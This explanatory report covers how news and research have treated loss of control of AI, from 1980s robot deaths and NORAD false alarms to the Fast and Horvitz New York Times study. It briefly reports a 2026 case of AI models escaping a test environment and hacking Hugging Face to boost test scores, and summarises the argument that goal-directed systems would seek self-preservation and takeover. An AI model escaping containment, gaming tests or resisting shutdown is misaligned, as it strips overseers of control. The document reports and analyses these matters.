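# Loss of control of AI as a theme in news coverage and public concern since the 1980s

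## What does "loss of control" mean in news about AI, and how is a news theme measured?

Loss of control of AI is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term covers everything from a single incident to humanity permanently losing control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) traces the worry back more than 150 years to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing later cited when he wrote about the same possibility. The fear has appeared in news stories since at least the 1980s, rarely at first and prominently in 2026. Measuring how prominent it is requires deciding which stories count, and specialists have no agreed rule for that.

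*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared definitions from researchers, legislators and expert panels and found no common one. A major difference is whether people could regain control. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves room for recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for severe cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The *Playbook* instead suggests a scale that starts with "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent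 and as severe as human extinction.

### Four things that news stories run together

Journalists use the phrase more loosely. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would raise their test scores. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME that observers saw this as the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. In this most modest sense of the phrase, a system escapes its operators in one incident. The episode would probably not meet the Safety Report's definition and would rank near the bottom of Stix and colleagues' scale, because OpenAI eventually noticed and intervened, and the damage known at the time was limited.

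A permanent takeover, by contrast, is so far hypothetical. For example, a system could copy itself onto computers in many countries, so that switching off one copy leaves the others running. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument for why this might happen. The argument is that resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to seek them. Takeover is one source of existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or an irreversible catastrophe of similar scale. A single article can cover both an incident and the possibility of a takeover. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story on the Hugging Face breach,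 quoted Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who took the hack as a warning against making models smarter.

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, as distinct from harm an AI system does against its operators' wishes. A fraudster who uses AI to fake a relative's voice and extract money is misusing it, and the software is doing what the fraudster wants. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists deepfake fraud under misuse in its summary of the Safety Report. The two categories can overlap, since someone could instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

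In gradual dependence, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Researchers call this passive loss of control, and it requires neither an AI escaping nor anyone acting maliciously. The Safety Report gives a small example of how it might start: after some months of working with AI assistance, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. That decline would not count as a loss of control by itself. Gruetzemacher describes the extreme case, in which societies have lost the skills to manage without AI or cannot agree to switch it off. Experts disagree about whether to classify passive cases as loss of control. The Safety Report's section on loss of control leaves them out, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes them. An opinion column about over-reliance on chatbots is therefore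 a loss-of-control story under the Consensus definition but not under the Safety Report's.

### Frames, agendas and amplified risks

Two reporters can agree on what happened and still present it very differently. The angle from which a story presents an issue is called a frame. Entman's *Framing* (1993) pulled the idea together from scattered earlier work, such as the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974). It describes framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, in a way that defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement or recommends a remedy, though one text need not do all four.

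Much of the coverage of the Hugging Face breach described it with the word "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked specialists whether the word fitted. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thought it did not, because the system had a task and cheated to complete it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted "rogue" if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant a machine with malicious goals of its own. The interpretation matters because the natural response to a rebellious machine is to stop building more capable ones, while the response to a badly sealed test is better engineering.

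Such wording often involves anthropomorphism, describing a machine as if it had human thoughts, feelings or intentions. For example, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) included the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own".

Frames can change judgements. Entman's main example is an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The certain option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22 percent when it was described as 400 people dying. Entman also warns that a frame researchers detect in a text may not influence its readers, who bring their own beliefs to it.

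Framing concerns how the news presents an issue. Agenda-setting is the influence of news on which issues people and politicians think are important. McCombs and Shaw (1972) introduced the idea in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, a study of the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues and found that the answers closely matched what the voters' news sources had been covering.

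Later researchers have repeated the exercise many times. They usually rank issues by amount of coverage and by how many people call them important, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, reports that most of these correlations are +0.5 or higher. The effect is stronger among people who find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. In one comparison of newspaper readers, the correlation was +0.68 for people with a high need for guidance and +0.29 for people with a low need.

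If the public agenda has room for only a few issues, one worry about AI might crowd out another. The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk lowers concern about immediate harms, which are harms that AI already causes or could cause now, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Agenda-setting theory makes this conceivable, but testing it requires evidence about readers.

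The third idea comes from the study of hazards. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) sought to explain why some risks that technical experts consider minor cause great public alarm and real economic damage. They argued that hazards interact with psychology, social groups and culture in ways that can strengthen or weaken the public response. Scientists, opinion leaders and news organisations first filter, interpret and pass on information about the risk. Audiences and institutions then respond, sometimes with effects far from the original event.

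The link between news coverage and public concern is well documented for genetically modified food. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that people saw more risk and less benefit in such food when media attention rose. Their sense of risk seemed to fade as coverage declined, but their view of the benefits stayed low for at least a year. *Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences’ risk perception* suggests that, in health scares, news may have more influence when people have no direct experience of the threat. The same should apply to loss of control of AI, since very few readers have experienced it directly.

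The idea is hard to apply to AI, however, because coverage is "amplified" only if it exceeds a technical estimate of the risk, and experts have no agreed estimate for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. Counting stories therefore cannot show whether a surge is exaggeration or overdue attention to something the press had neglected.

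### How a study turns news into numbers

A sound count shows how much coverage a theme received. Content analysis is the systematic labelling of texts so that themes can be counted. A researcher chooses a corpus, the collection of texts to analyse, and then the search terms that pick out articles about AI. People or software label each article according to whether it contains the theme. The researcher then divides the number of articles that contain the theme by a total.

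Each of these steps can change the result. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) searched a global news database for 41 AI-related terms and found about 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Restricting these to national news outlets left 235,636, and keeping only outlets with a usable rating of political bias left 163,314. The study could retrieve the text of only 42,853 of these, about a quarter, largely because of paywalls and missing pages. Its findings describe only those articles, and newspapers that charge for access may well cover AI differently from those that do not.

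"Loss of control" can also describe a car skidding on ice, and Stix and colleagues found the phrase used with different meanings in aviation, nuclear safety and pharmaceuticals. A search for those exact words would include an article about a self-driving car that skids, but would miss one about machines that resist shutdown if it didn't contain the phrase.

Precision and recall measure such errors. Precision is the fraction of labelled items that fit the label, and recall is the fraction of items fitting the label that received it. Suppose 60 articles in a corpus concern loss of control, and software labels 50 articles, 45 of them correctly. Precision is 45 out of 50, or 0.90, and recall is 45 out of 60, or 0.75. A broader search usually raises recall and lowers precision.

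Allaham and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether each article described an effect of AI on people or society. To check it, one of the researchers labelled 300 articles by hand, and the model scored 0.81 for precision and 0.83 for recall, averaged over the "yes" and "no" labels. Those scores are respectable, but they cover only that first sorting step and do not measure how well a model recognises loss of control, which is rarer and vaguer.

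Some studies use sentiment analysis, the automatic scoring of text as positive, neutral or negative. It is a poor substitute for labelling themes, because a negative article about AI may be entirely about lost jobs. Entman made a related criticism of content analysis in general, that coders often add up positive and negative statements as if a headline and a remark in the last paragraph were equally important.

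### Share and count

An invented example illustrates why the choice of total matters. A newspaper runs 100 articles on AI in one year, 2 of them on loss of control. In a later year it runs 1,000 articles on AI, 60 of them on loss of control.

| Invented example | Earlier year | Later year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Articles on loss of control (count) | 2 | 60 | 30 times |
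| Count divided by AI articles (share) | 2% | 6% | 3 times |

The count is the number of AI articles that mention loss of control, and the share is the percentage of AI articles that do. The share measures whether the theme became a bigger part of a newspaper's AI coverage. The count measures how much the newspaper published on the theme, and so how many chances a regular reader had to come across it. If AI coverage grows tenfold and the share triples, the count grows thirtyfold. Both the threefold and thirtyfold figures are correct, but reporting only the second may suggest that editors became thirty times more worried, when most of the growth came from their interest in AI as a whole. A study of the theme in the New York Times from 1986 to 2016 used shares.

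Early shares are sensitive to small changes because they are based on few articles. One more loss-of-control article in the earlier year would raise that year's share to 3% and reduce the later rise from a tripling to a doubling. Labelling errors can have a similar effect. If software identified every loss-of-control article but also mislabelled 1% of the others as loss-of-control, it would count about 3 articles in the earlier year and 69 in the later one, and the share would appear to slightly more than double. The long-run trend for a rare theme is therefore only as reliable as the labelling in the years when its share was lowest.

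### Why coverage is not public opinion

A count of articles is evidence of what reporters and editors chose to cover. It is not a reliable measure of public mood, because people ignore much of what they read. Even McCombs, a proponent of the theory that news coverage influences which subjects people consider important, gives the example of Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky. Despite enormous coverage, most Americans refused to judge his performance as president by it. When coverage does convince people that a subject is important, they may still not believe that a disaster is likely.

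A match between coverage and concern also does not show which came first. Editors may be responding to worried readers, or an event such as the Hugging Face breach may have alarmed editors and readers at once. Pollsters can measure how worried people are if they ask comparable samples the same question over time. To find out whether the news made people worried, researchers need further evidence, such as an experiment in which they give randomly assigned groups different versions of a story and compare their answers.

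## How much did the theme grow in the New York Times between 1986 and 2016?

Between the late 1980s and the mid-2010s, the share of New York Times articles on AI that raised the fear of losing control of it more than tripled. Fast and Horvitz (2017) found this in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by paying people to label thousands of passages from thirty years of the newspaper. No other published count of the theme appears to cover so long a period, so what is known about its early growth depends heavily on their method.

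### From 3 million articles to 8,000 paragraphs

The researchers began with the more than 3 million articles the newspaper published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They used the Times's public database of article details, including web addresses, to find each article and copy its text.

They then cut the articles into paragraphs. Paid workers would have taken a long time to label whole articles and would too often have missed the relevant passage. Single sentences can leave out necessary context. For example, one paragraph described AI's potential to benefit humanity, then warned in the next sentence that a link with weapons could hold back "its" advancement. Anyone who saw only the second sentence could not tell that "its" meant AI.

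This left tens of millions of paragraphs, too many to label by hand. The researchers kept only those that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which came to more than 8,000. They included "robot" to catch more material and planned to remove irrelevant paragraphs later.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, labelled each paragraph independently. They rated how relevant it was to AI and how pessimistic or optimistic it was about AI's future, both on five-point scales, and marked which hopes and concerns it contained from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and military uses. The labelling cost $3,825 in total, at 15 cents a task.

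The list defined loss of control as humans losing control of powerful AI systems. Its examples were Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*. Much recent news uses the term more broadly, to include a single system escaping a test. A separate entry covered a harmful "singularity", a burst of technological growth in which machines might replace or kill people. A paragraph about human extinction could therefore have gone under either heading, or both.

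The three workers often disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a particular concern, so the researchers had to decide how many votes a label needed. To test the options, they read every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as expressing concern about military uses of AI, and judged for themselves whether it did.

| Votes required | Precision | Recall (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.81 | 1.00 |
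| Two | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Requiring two votes removed all the false labels but also about four in ten of the genuine ones. Fast and Horvitz required only one vote because many of the concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, came up only 231 times in the corpus.

To measure the trend, the study first dropped any paragraph with an average relevance rating of 3 or lower, then counted any article with at least one paragraph left as an AI article. An AI article counted as expressing a fear of losing control if at least one of its remaining paragraphs had that label. The yearly share was the number of these articles divided by the number of AI articles that year.

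### What they found

The newspaper's coverage of AI fell at the start of the "AI winter" of 1987, when funding and interest declined because the technology had not lived up to its promises. Coverage reached its lowest level in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. According to HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast's summary of the study for general readers, AI articles made up more than four times as large a share of the newspaper in 2016 as in 2009. The researchers were unsure what caused the rise, but noted that it followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI, and a front-page story on a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California.

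Fast called the growth in fear of losing control "perhaps our most surprising finding". A 2009 article that contributed to this finding reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control over systems used for anything from waging war to answering customers' calls. Worries that machines lack ethics and that they will take people's jobs also became more common. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

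The newspaper's overall tone stayed fairly steady as the theme grew. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, while the number of both increased. The theme could grow without changing this balance because most AI articles did not mention losing control, and an article that did could still be hopeful overall. The measure of tone is coarse. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was even slightly above the midpoint, and workers agreed only 70% of the time when separating optimism from pessimism.

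A tripled share implies a much larger rise in the number of articles about losing control of AI, because AI coverage as a whole was also growing. Korneeva and Salge, in *Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence*, used a stricter rule to count AI articles in the New York Times. They found 162 in the whole of the 1980s, or about 16 a year, and 95 in 2015 alone, roughly a sixfold increase in the yearly number. If the share of articles about losing control tripled over the same period, their number grew about eighteenfold. This is a rough estimate because it combines two studies that selected articles differently.

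### What else the newspaper linked with AI

The Times attaches subject keywords to its articles, and Fast and Horvitz used them to trace what the newspaper associated with AI in each period. They scored keywords by mutual information, which is high when two things occur together much more often than chance would predict. For example, if 25 of the 80 articles with the keyword "space" were AI articles, the score would be high, because AI articles were a tiny part of the newspaper. The table shows some of the keywords they published.

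| Period | Keywords strongly associated with AI |
|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | space weapons, speech, automation, psychology |
| 1990–1994 | science fiction, handwriting, volcanoes, supercomputers |
| 1995–1999 | chess, Mars, computer games, remote control systems |
| 2000–2004 | drones, vacuum cleaners, nanotechnology, longevity |
| 2005–2009 | search engines, voice recognition systems, GPS |
| 2010–2015 | driverless vehicles, empathy, start-ups, doomsday |

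Most of these keywords reflect the technology of the time. "Space weapons" comes from articles on President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan, which some people thought AI might one day control, and "chess" from the 1997 match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. "Doomsday", in the last period, is the only keyword that clearly refers to catastrophe, but it is weak evidence because a keyword needed only two AI articles to make the list. The link between AI and science fiction was strongest in the early 1990s, well before the fear of losing control became common.

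Fast and Horvitz also looked at 1956 to 1986, for which the Times provided only abstracts, short descriptions of each article. Just 40 of these mentioned AI, the earliest from 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. In the 1950s "robot" usually meant a missile, and in the 1960s and 1970s it often meant a spacecraft. The first abstract about fears that AI would take people's jobs dates from the early 1980s, as does the first to report a death caused by a robot, in which a mechanical arm killed a factory worker. Fast and Horvitz considered this material too sparse to extend their trends. They list no abstracts about losing control of AI, but the fear may still have been present, since a description of a line or two could easily leave it out.

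### How reliable is the tripling?

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The "1980s" in the comparison cover only 1986 to 1989, and AI coverage was shrinking for part of that time. The 231 mentions average seven or eight a year, but there must have been few in the early years, since most AI articles appeared after 2009. A single article could also contain several mentions.

Fast and Horvitz give no error margins, but an invented example shows how wide they could be. Suppose the newspaper ran 200 AI articles between 1986 and 1989, of which 8 (4%) raised the fear of losing control, and that the share later reached 12%. A count as low as 8 depends a good deal on luck, such as whether a relevant book or film happened to come out. By a standard statistical calculation, it is compatible with an underlying average of about 3.5 to 16 articles, so the underlying share could have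 grown by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 7. The researchers covered the whole newspaper and not a sample, so the tripling fairly describes the articles as labelled. It is uncertain whether the early figure reflects how editors generally treated the subject or just a handful of articles.

Labelling adds further uncertainty. The researchers checked precision and recall for military uses only, and a killer drone is easier to recognise than a loss of control. It is unclear, for example, whether a worker should mark a self-driving car that ignores its driver. The check also covered only paragraphs that at least one worker had marked, so the recall of 1.00 for a single vote does not account for any that all three missed. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that true recall would be lower.

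Even for military uses, only 18% of the genuine paragraphs received all three votes, which suggests that individual workers missed many of them. If the same figures applied to loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be genuine, and a two-vote rule would have kept only about 110 of those, fewer than four a year. The one-vote rule was therefore reasonable, though it made the labels less accurate.

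A constant rate of these false labels would tend to hide the growth, but the errors would exaggerate it if workers recognised the fear of losing control of AI more readily in recent articles. The same pool of workers labelled every period, which should have kept the standard fairly even. But people who had grown up with *The Terminator* may have found a worry from 2015 easier to spot than one phrased in the technical language of 1986.

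The choice of filter words is a more serious problem. An article about a "computer" that no one could switch off would not have entered the corpus unless it also mentioned AI or a robot. If reporters in the 1980s tended to write about runaway computers and later reporters about runaway AI, some of the increase reflects a change in vocabulary. The filter also worked on single paragraphs, so it would have missed a warning about "these machines" even if the article mentioned AI elsewhere. The Times often prints "A.I." with full stops, as in "Good News: A.I. Is Getting Cheaper," a 2018 headline cited by Korneeva and Salge. Fast and Horvitz do not say whether their search for "AI" allowed for this. If it did not, they probably missed some recent paragraphs, which could have affected the trend in either direction.

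The list of concerns may also favour recent fears. The researchers based it partly on the study behind the Asilomar meeting and partly on a Stanford project launched in 2014 to examine AI's long-term effects. Worries that were common in 1986 but had faded by then were less likely to appear on it.

Finally, a paragraph could be labelled as containing a concern even if its writer did not share it. A review of a film about a robot uprising could count, as could an interview in which a scientist dismissed the idea. References to AI in fiction also became more common over the period, and Fast and Horvitz do not separate film plots from reports about real research, so some of the growth may have come from arts coverage.

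### One newspaper and the public

The study's title refers to "public perception", and the study interprets the trends as signs of a growing public belief that dangerous AI may soon be possible. It uses the Times because no other corpus went back so far. That is a good reason, but it does not make Times readers typical of the public. Korneeva and Salge, who used the newspaper for the same purpose, mention the concern that it represents the views of white, educated Americans. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) points out that several of the largest studies of AI coverage rely heavily on the Times, although the wider public tends to get its news from free websites.

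In the HackerNoon article, Fast contrasted the growing fear with the caution of AI experts, who had become more sceptical that radical progress was near. Fast worried that this mismatch could lead to badly designed regulation. That argument needs evidence of what the public believed, but the labels cover only what one newspaper printed. The study cites two opinion polls, from 2015 and 2016, as consistent with its findings, but neither tracked opinion over time.

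To look beyond the newspaper, the researchers mainly used Reddit, a large online discussion site. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on the paragraphs the workers had labelled. It estimated the probability that a text was about losing control of AI, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. They then ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and counted those with a probability of at least 90%. The trend resembled the newspaper's over the same years.

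They also checked the classifier against 100 Reddit posts that they had labelled by hand, and found a precision of 0.8. So most of the posts it picked out were probably about losing control, and Reddit users seem to have raised the subject more often. But the test was so small that, even if the classifier had picked out all 100 posts, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.87.

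The check provides limited independent support, because the classifier was trained to recognize loss of control from the newspaper's paragraphs and the workers' one-vote labels. It would have inherited any consistent mistakes in those labels, and it was best at finding posts that used the newspaper's vocabulary. If Reddit users had worried about losing control in 2010 but used their own slang, and had picked up the press's phrases by 2015, the classifier would have shown growing concern when only the wording had changed. Fast and Horvitz give no recall figure for Reddit, so readers cannot rule this out. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) warns that a classifier's errors can distort any statistics calculated from its output, and raises the question of whether a classifier built for one context can be used in another.

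Reddit users also read and share the news, so both trends might reflect the same headlines. The posts begin in 2010, so they cannot confirm the tripling, which is measured against the 1980s.

### Later studies of the same newspaper

No published study appears to have extended the loss-of-control series beyond 2016 or repeated it with new labels. The most similar later studies measured other things, but they help show which of the original results depend on method.

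Korneeva and Salge covered the Times from 1980 to 2020. They searched for more terms, including "machine learning" and "neural network", but left out "robot". They kept an article only if it used their terms at least twice, because a single mention often meant little, as in an article about a lottery winner interested in AI. Their final corpus of 2,543 articles also shows a lull in the 1990s, with only 106 articles. But the sharp rise came in 2015, when the number went from 33 to 95, rather than in 2009. The peak was in 2018, with 552 articles.

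Several other studies date the surge in AI coverage to between 2014 and 2016, according to the literature review by Ryazanov and colleagues. One plausible explanation is that passing mentions of AI increased first and articles mainly about AI followed some years later. Fast and Horvitz included articles with only a passing mention in their total. Such articles seldom discuss loss of control, so the theme's share might have grown at a different rate if they had counted only articles mainly about AI. Korneeva and Salge did not measure the fear of losing control, so their work cannot show whether it would have.

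*Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?* (Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen, 2022) came closer to the theme. Cools and colleagues collected articles on AI and automation published in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020, and analysed 1,039 by hand to see how each presented the technology. Their "Frankenstein monster" frame covers stories in which people have already lost control, and their "Kasparov syndrome" frame covers stories in which they might. But both frames also include machines taking people's jobs, which Fast and Horvitz counted separately. Cools and colleagues do not report how common the two frames were in each year, so their results cannot be used to check the tripling. They found more positive than negative coverage overall, as the earlier study did, but judged it more dystopian until the end of the 1990s.

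In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (August 2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans cited the 2017 study for its thirty-year record and wrote that there was relatively little large-scale research on how people discuss AI. Their corpus of 371,312 newspaper articles runs from 2018 to mid-2024, which leaves a gap after the original series ends, and they used it to map topics, not to count how often this fear appeared. Fast and Horvitz released their labelled paragraphs for download in June 2021, so other researchers could recheck the early years, where the evidence is weakest, without collecting the articles again.

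## What did the press say about machines out of control before 2009?

In the early 1980s newspapers mostly wrote about machines out of control after something had gone wrong, such as a robot killing a mechanic or a military computer showing a missile attack that was not happening. From 1993 onwards the best-known warnings were predictions about machines more intelligent than people. But newspapers kept reporting on dangerous faults in ordinary systems, and the most famous hostile machine intelligence in film had already appeared in 1984.

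No published study appears to have counted stories about machines out of control from before 1986, so the surviving articles show what kinds newspapers ran but not how common each kind was. Fast and Horvitz's count starts in 1986, and its search terms would have missed a typical report of a false missile alert because reporters just blamed a "computer".

### Workers killed by factory robots

In January 1979 a one-ton robot killed Robert Williams, aged 25, at a Ford plant in Michigan. The Computer History Museum, in *What Happened on January 25th*, calls him the first person killed by a robot. The machine fetched parts from storage but worked too slowly, and Williams was collecting a part himself when its arm hit his head. His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanism and made no warning noise. In August 1983 a jury awarded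 them $10 million.

The New York Times ran an Associated Press item on the verdict under the headline "Jury Awards $10 Million In Killing by Robot". The family's lawyer, Paul Rosen, blamed people, and IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago* quotes him warning against a return to the Industrial Revolution's idea that workers are expendable.

Reports of a second death used more dramatic language. Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old repairman, died in July 1981 while checking a faulty robot at a Kawasaki factory in Akashi, Japan. According to IFLScience, he had jumped over a safety fence and reportedly switched the robot on by accident. Japanese officials disclosed the death only in December, and some headlines then said that a robot had stabbed a man to death. *Beware of robots!* (1982), published that June in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, repeated a London Daily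 Telegraph report that a robot had gone berserk and killed a man, apparently in the same accident. It added that the fictional idea of robots as "mechanical monsters" was coming close to reality, and that British safety officials and a trade association had written a guide to keep robots "subservient".

The guide dealt with an ordinary hazard. The trade association said that robots moved faster and less predictably than other machinery, and that a welding arm could burn or kill anyone who got in the way. By 1985 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for workers, was attributing most robot accidents to human error. In *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, the Los Angeles Times reported the organization's advice that robots should give a signal if they start to move near a worker.

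These cases involved loss of control only in the limited sense that a worker could not stop a machine in time. If Urada did press the switch, the robot probably followed its instructions, although "berserk" implies that it acted against them.

### False alarms at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, wrongly showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was about to call the president when he learned of the error, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

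The story leaked quickly to the Washington Post and the New York Times. After Pentagon briefings, the press reported that a staff member had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live system. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the false attack came from simulation software connected with a test, not from a "wrong tape". The press account made the false alarm seem like an employee's mistake, which better training could prevent. But if routine testing can produce a convincing attack on the live screens, the system itself needs redesigning.

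Years later, people familiar with the episode described it to UPI (2019) in more alarming terms. A scientist at the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, said that "Wimex", the military's worldwide command computer system, "was going to war" and had nearly taken the country with it. This description comes close to giving the computer a will of its own, although the computer had only displayed false data.

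Two more alerts followed in June 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *US computer goof alerts planes for Soviet 'attack'* (1980) reported that a faulty computer had put aircraft on alert for three minutes. One plane had taken off from Hawaii, and bomber crews had started their engines. The Pentagon had informed the White House, but officers called off the alert before the news could reach Carter or the defence secretary, Harold Brown.

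Three days after the first June alert, the same computer raised another. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false ‘alert’*, published on 9 June, quoted a Pentagon spokesman as saying that technicians had deliberately left the computer running to find out what was wrong with it. Under the safeguards described in the story, officers would need confirmation from other sources, such as satellites and radar stations, and only the president could order a missile launch. The Soviet news agency Tass replied that the world had spent several minutes "on the brink of a nuclear war", and that missiles might have flown if nobody had noticed the mistake.

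Brown's secret memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), was in some respects less reassuring than the press reports. It listed three incidents, including one on 28 May that lasted six seconds, and traced them all to a single component. It gave the 3 June incident's length as about 30 minutes, though the bombers may have been on alert for only three of those minutes. Technicians then changed the software to recognise a repeat of the error, but on 6 June it did not do so immediately. When the memo became public decades later, Time summarised it as good news and bad news. Warning computers might mislead "from time to time", but Brown saw no chance that anyone would take an irreversible step based on ambiguous computer information.

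The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two senators, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate the false alerts. Their *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* concentrated on the June incidents. The following May, the House Committee on Government Operations (1981) heard evidence on the failures of NORAD's computers.

None of the alerts meets the definition of loss of control, because people rejected the false warnings and kept command of the weapons. They came close in that officers with only minutes to decide might have had little choice but to believe the screen, and would then have had little real authority over the missiles. The underlying dispute between Tass and the Pentagon was whether human judgement would work under that pressure.

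### *WarGames* and *The Terminator*

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, the US military gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles because too many officers refused to launch during a drill. A teenager looking for new video games dials into the computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing after he hangs up, and tries to launch real missiles. The officers are afraid to switch it off, because the computers in the missile silos would treat a shutdown as proof that the enemy had destroyed headquarters.

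The plot therefore combines a break-in with a full loss of control, in which the operators cannot safely stop the machine. At least one leading film critic thought the film's message was that an overconfident computer would sooner or later kill everyone, but officials in Washington were more interested in the break-in.

According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, President Reagan described the plot of *WarGames* to cabinet members and members of Congress on 8 June. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Jerz, 2016) reproduces a New York Times passage that interprets his question as whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. Vessey returned a week later and said the problem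 was "much worse than you think".

*Is this a game, or is it real?*, an essay on the film, cites the media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who called the reaction a "media panic" and found that every major American news organisation had asked officials whether the plot could come true. That summer reporters also had a real case to cover, that of the 414s, a group of young hackers who had broken into computers at institutions including the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. *Computers need legal, technical protection* (Herman, 1983), a student newspaper story, used the film to introduce computer break-ins. A comic strip on the same page showed someone getting into a strategic defence computer in Colorado, which greeted the intruder as "Mr. President".

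Officials also treated the problem as people misusing computers. One of the 414s testified before a House subcommittee that autumn, and an official from Los Alamos compared hacking to a joyride in a stolen car. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984) recommended a national commission, more research and better training. It also criticized the media for "consistently" concentrating on hackers when the greatest threat came from authorized staff. Better passwords would not settle the separate question of whether a computer should be able to launch missiles.

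TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* probably gives the film too much credit by tracing a 1984 presidential directive on computer security largely to Reagan's viewing of it. The House report said that news of the 414s had drawn attention to weak security, and also cited concerns that had built up over years of computer crime and sabotage.

Some writers discussed the other half of the film's plot. In *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*, an article in the academic journal BYU Studies, Campbell (1985) used the film to discuss real false alarms. Campbell described the officer in charge, who has five minutes to decide whether to believe the computer's vivid display of incoming missiles.

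*The Terminator* (1984) went further than *WarGames*. A soldier from the future explains that the military had trusted Skynet, a network of defence computers, to run everything, and that it became intelligent and decided to exterminate humanity. Reviewers mostly treated the film as entertainment. Janet Maslin of the New York Times called it a B-movie with flair and thought it had too much mayhem. Skynet later became a standard example of losing control in arguments about real AI.

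### Could computers run "Star Wars"?

In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, which the press nicknamed "Star Wars". Destroying missiles soon after launch would leave only minutes or seconds to react, so computers would have to make many of the decisions. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials acknowledged that there might be no time to consult the president. Senator Paul Tsongas joked that R2-D2, the robot from the *Star Wars* films, should run for president.

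The best-known objection came from David Parnas, a software engineer who advised the US Navy and did not oppose military work in general. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the programme on computing. The New York Times reported his resignation under the headline "Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible".

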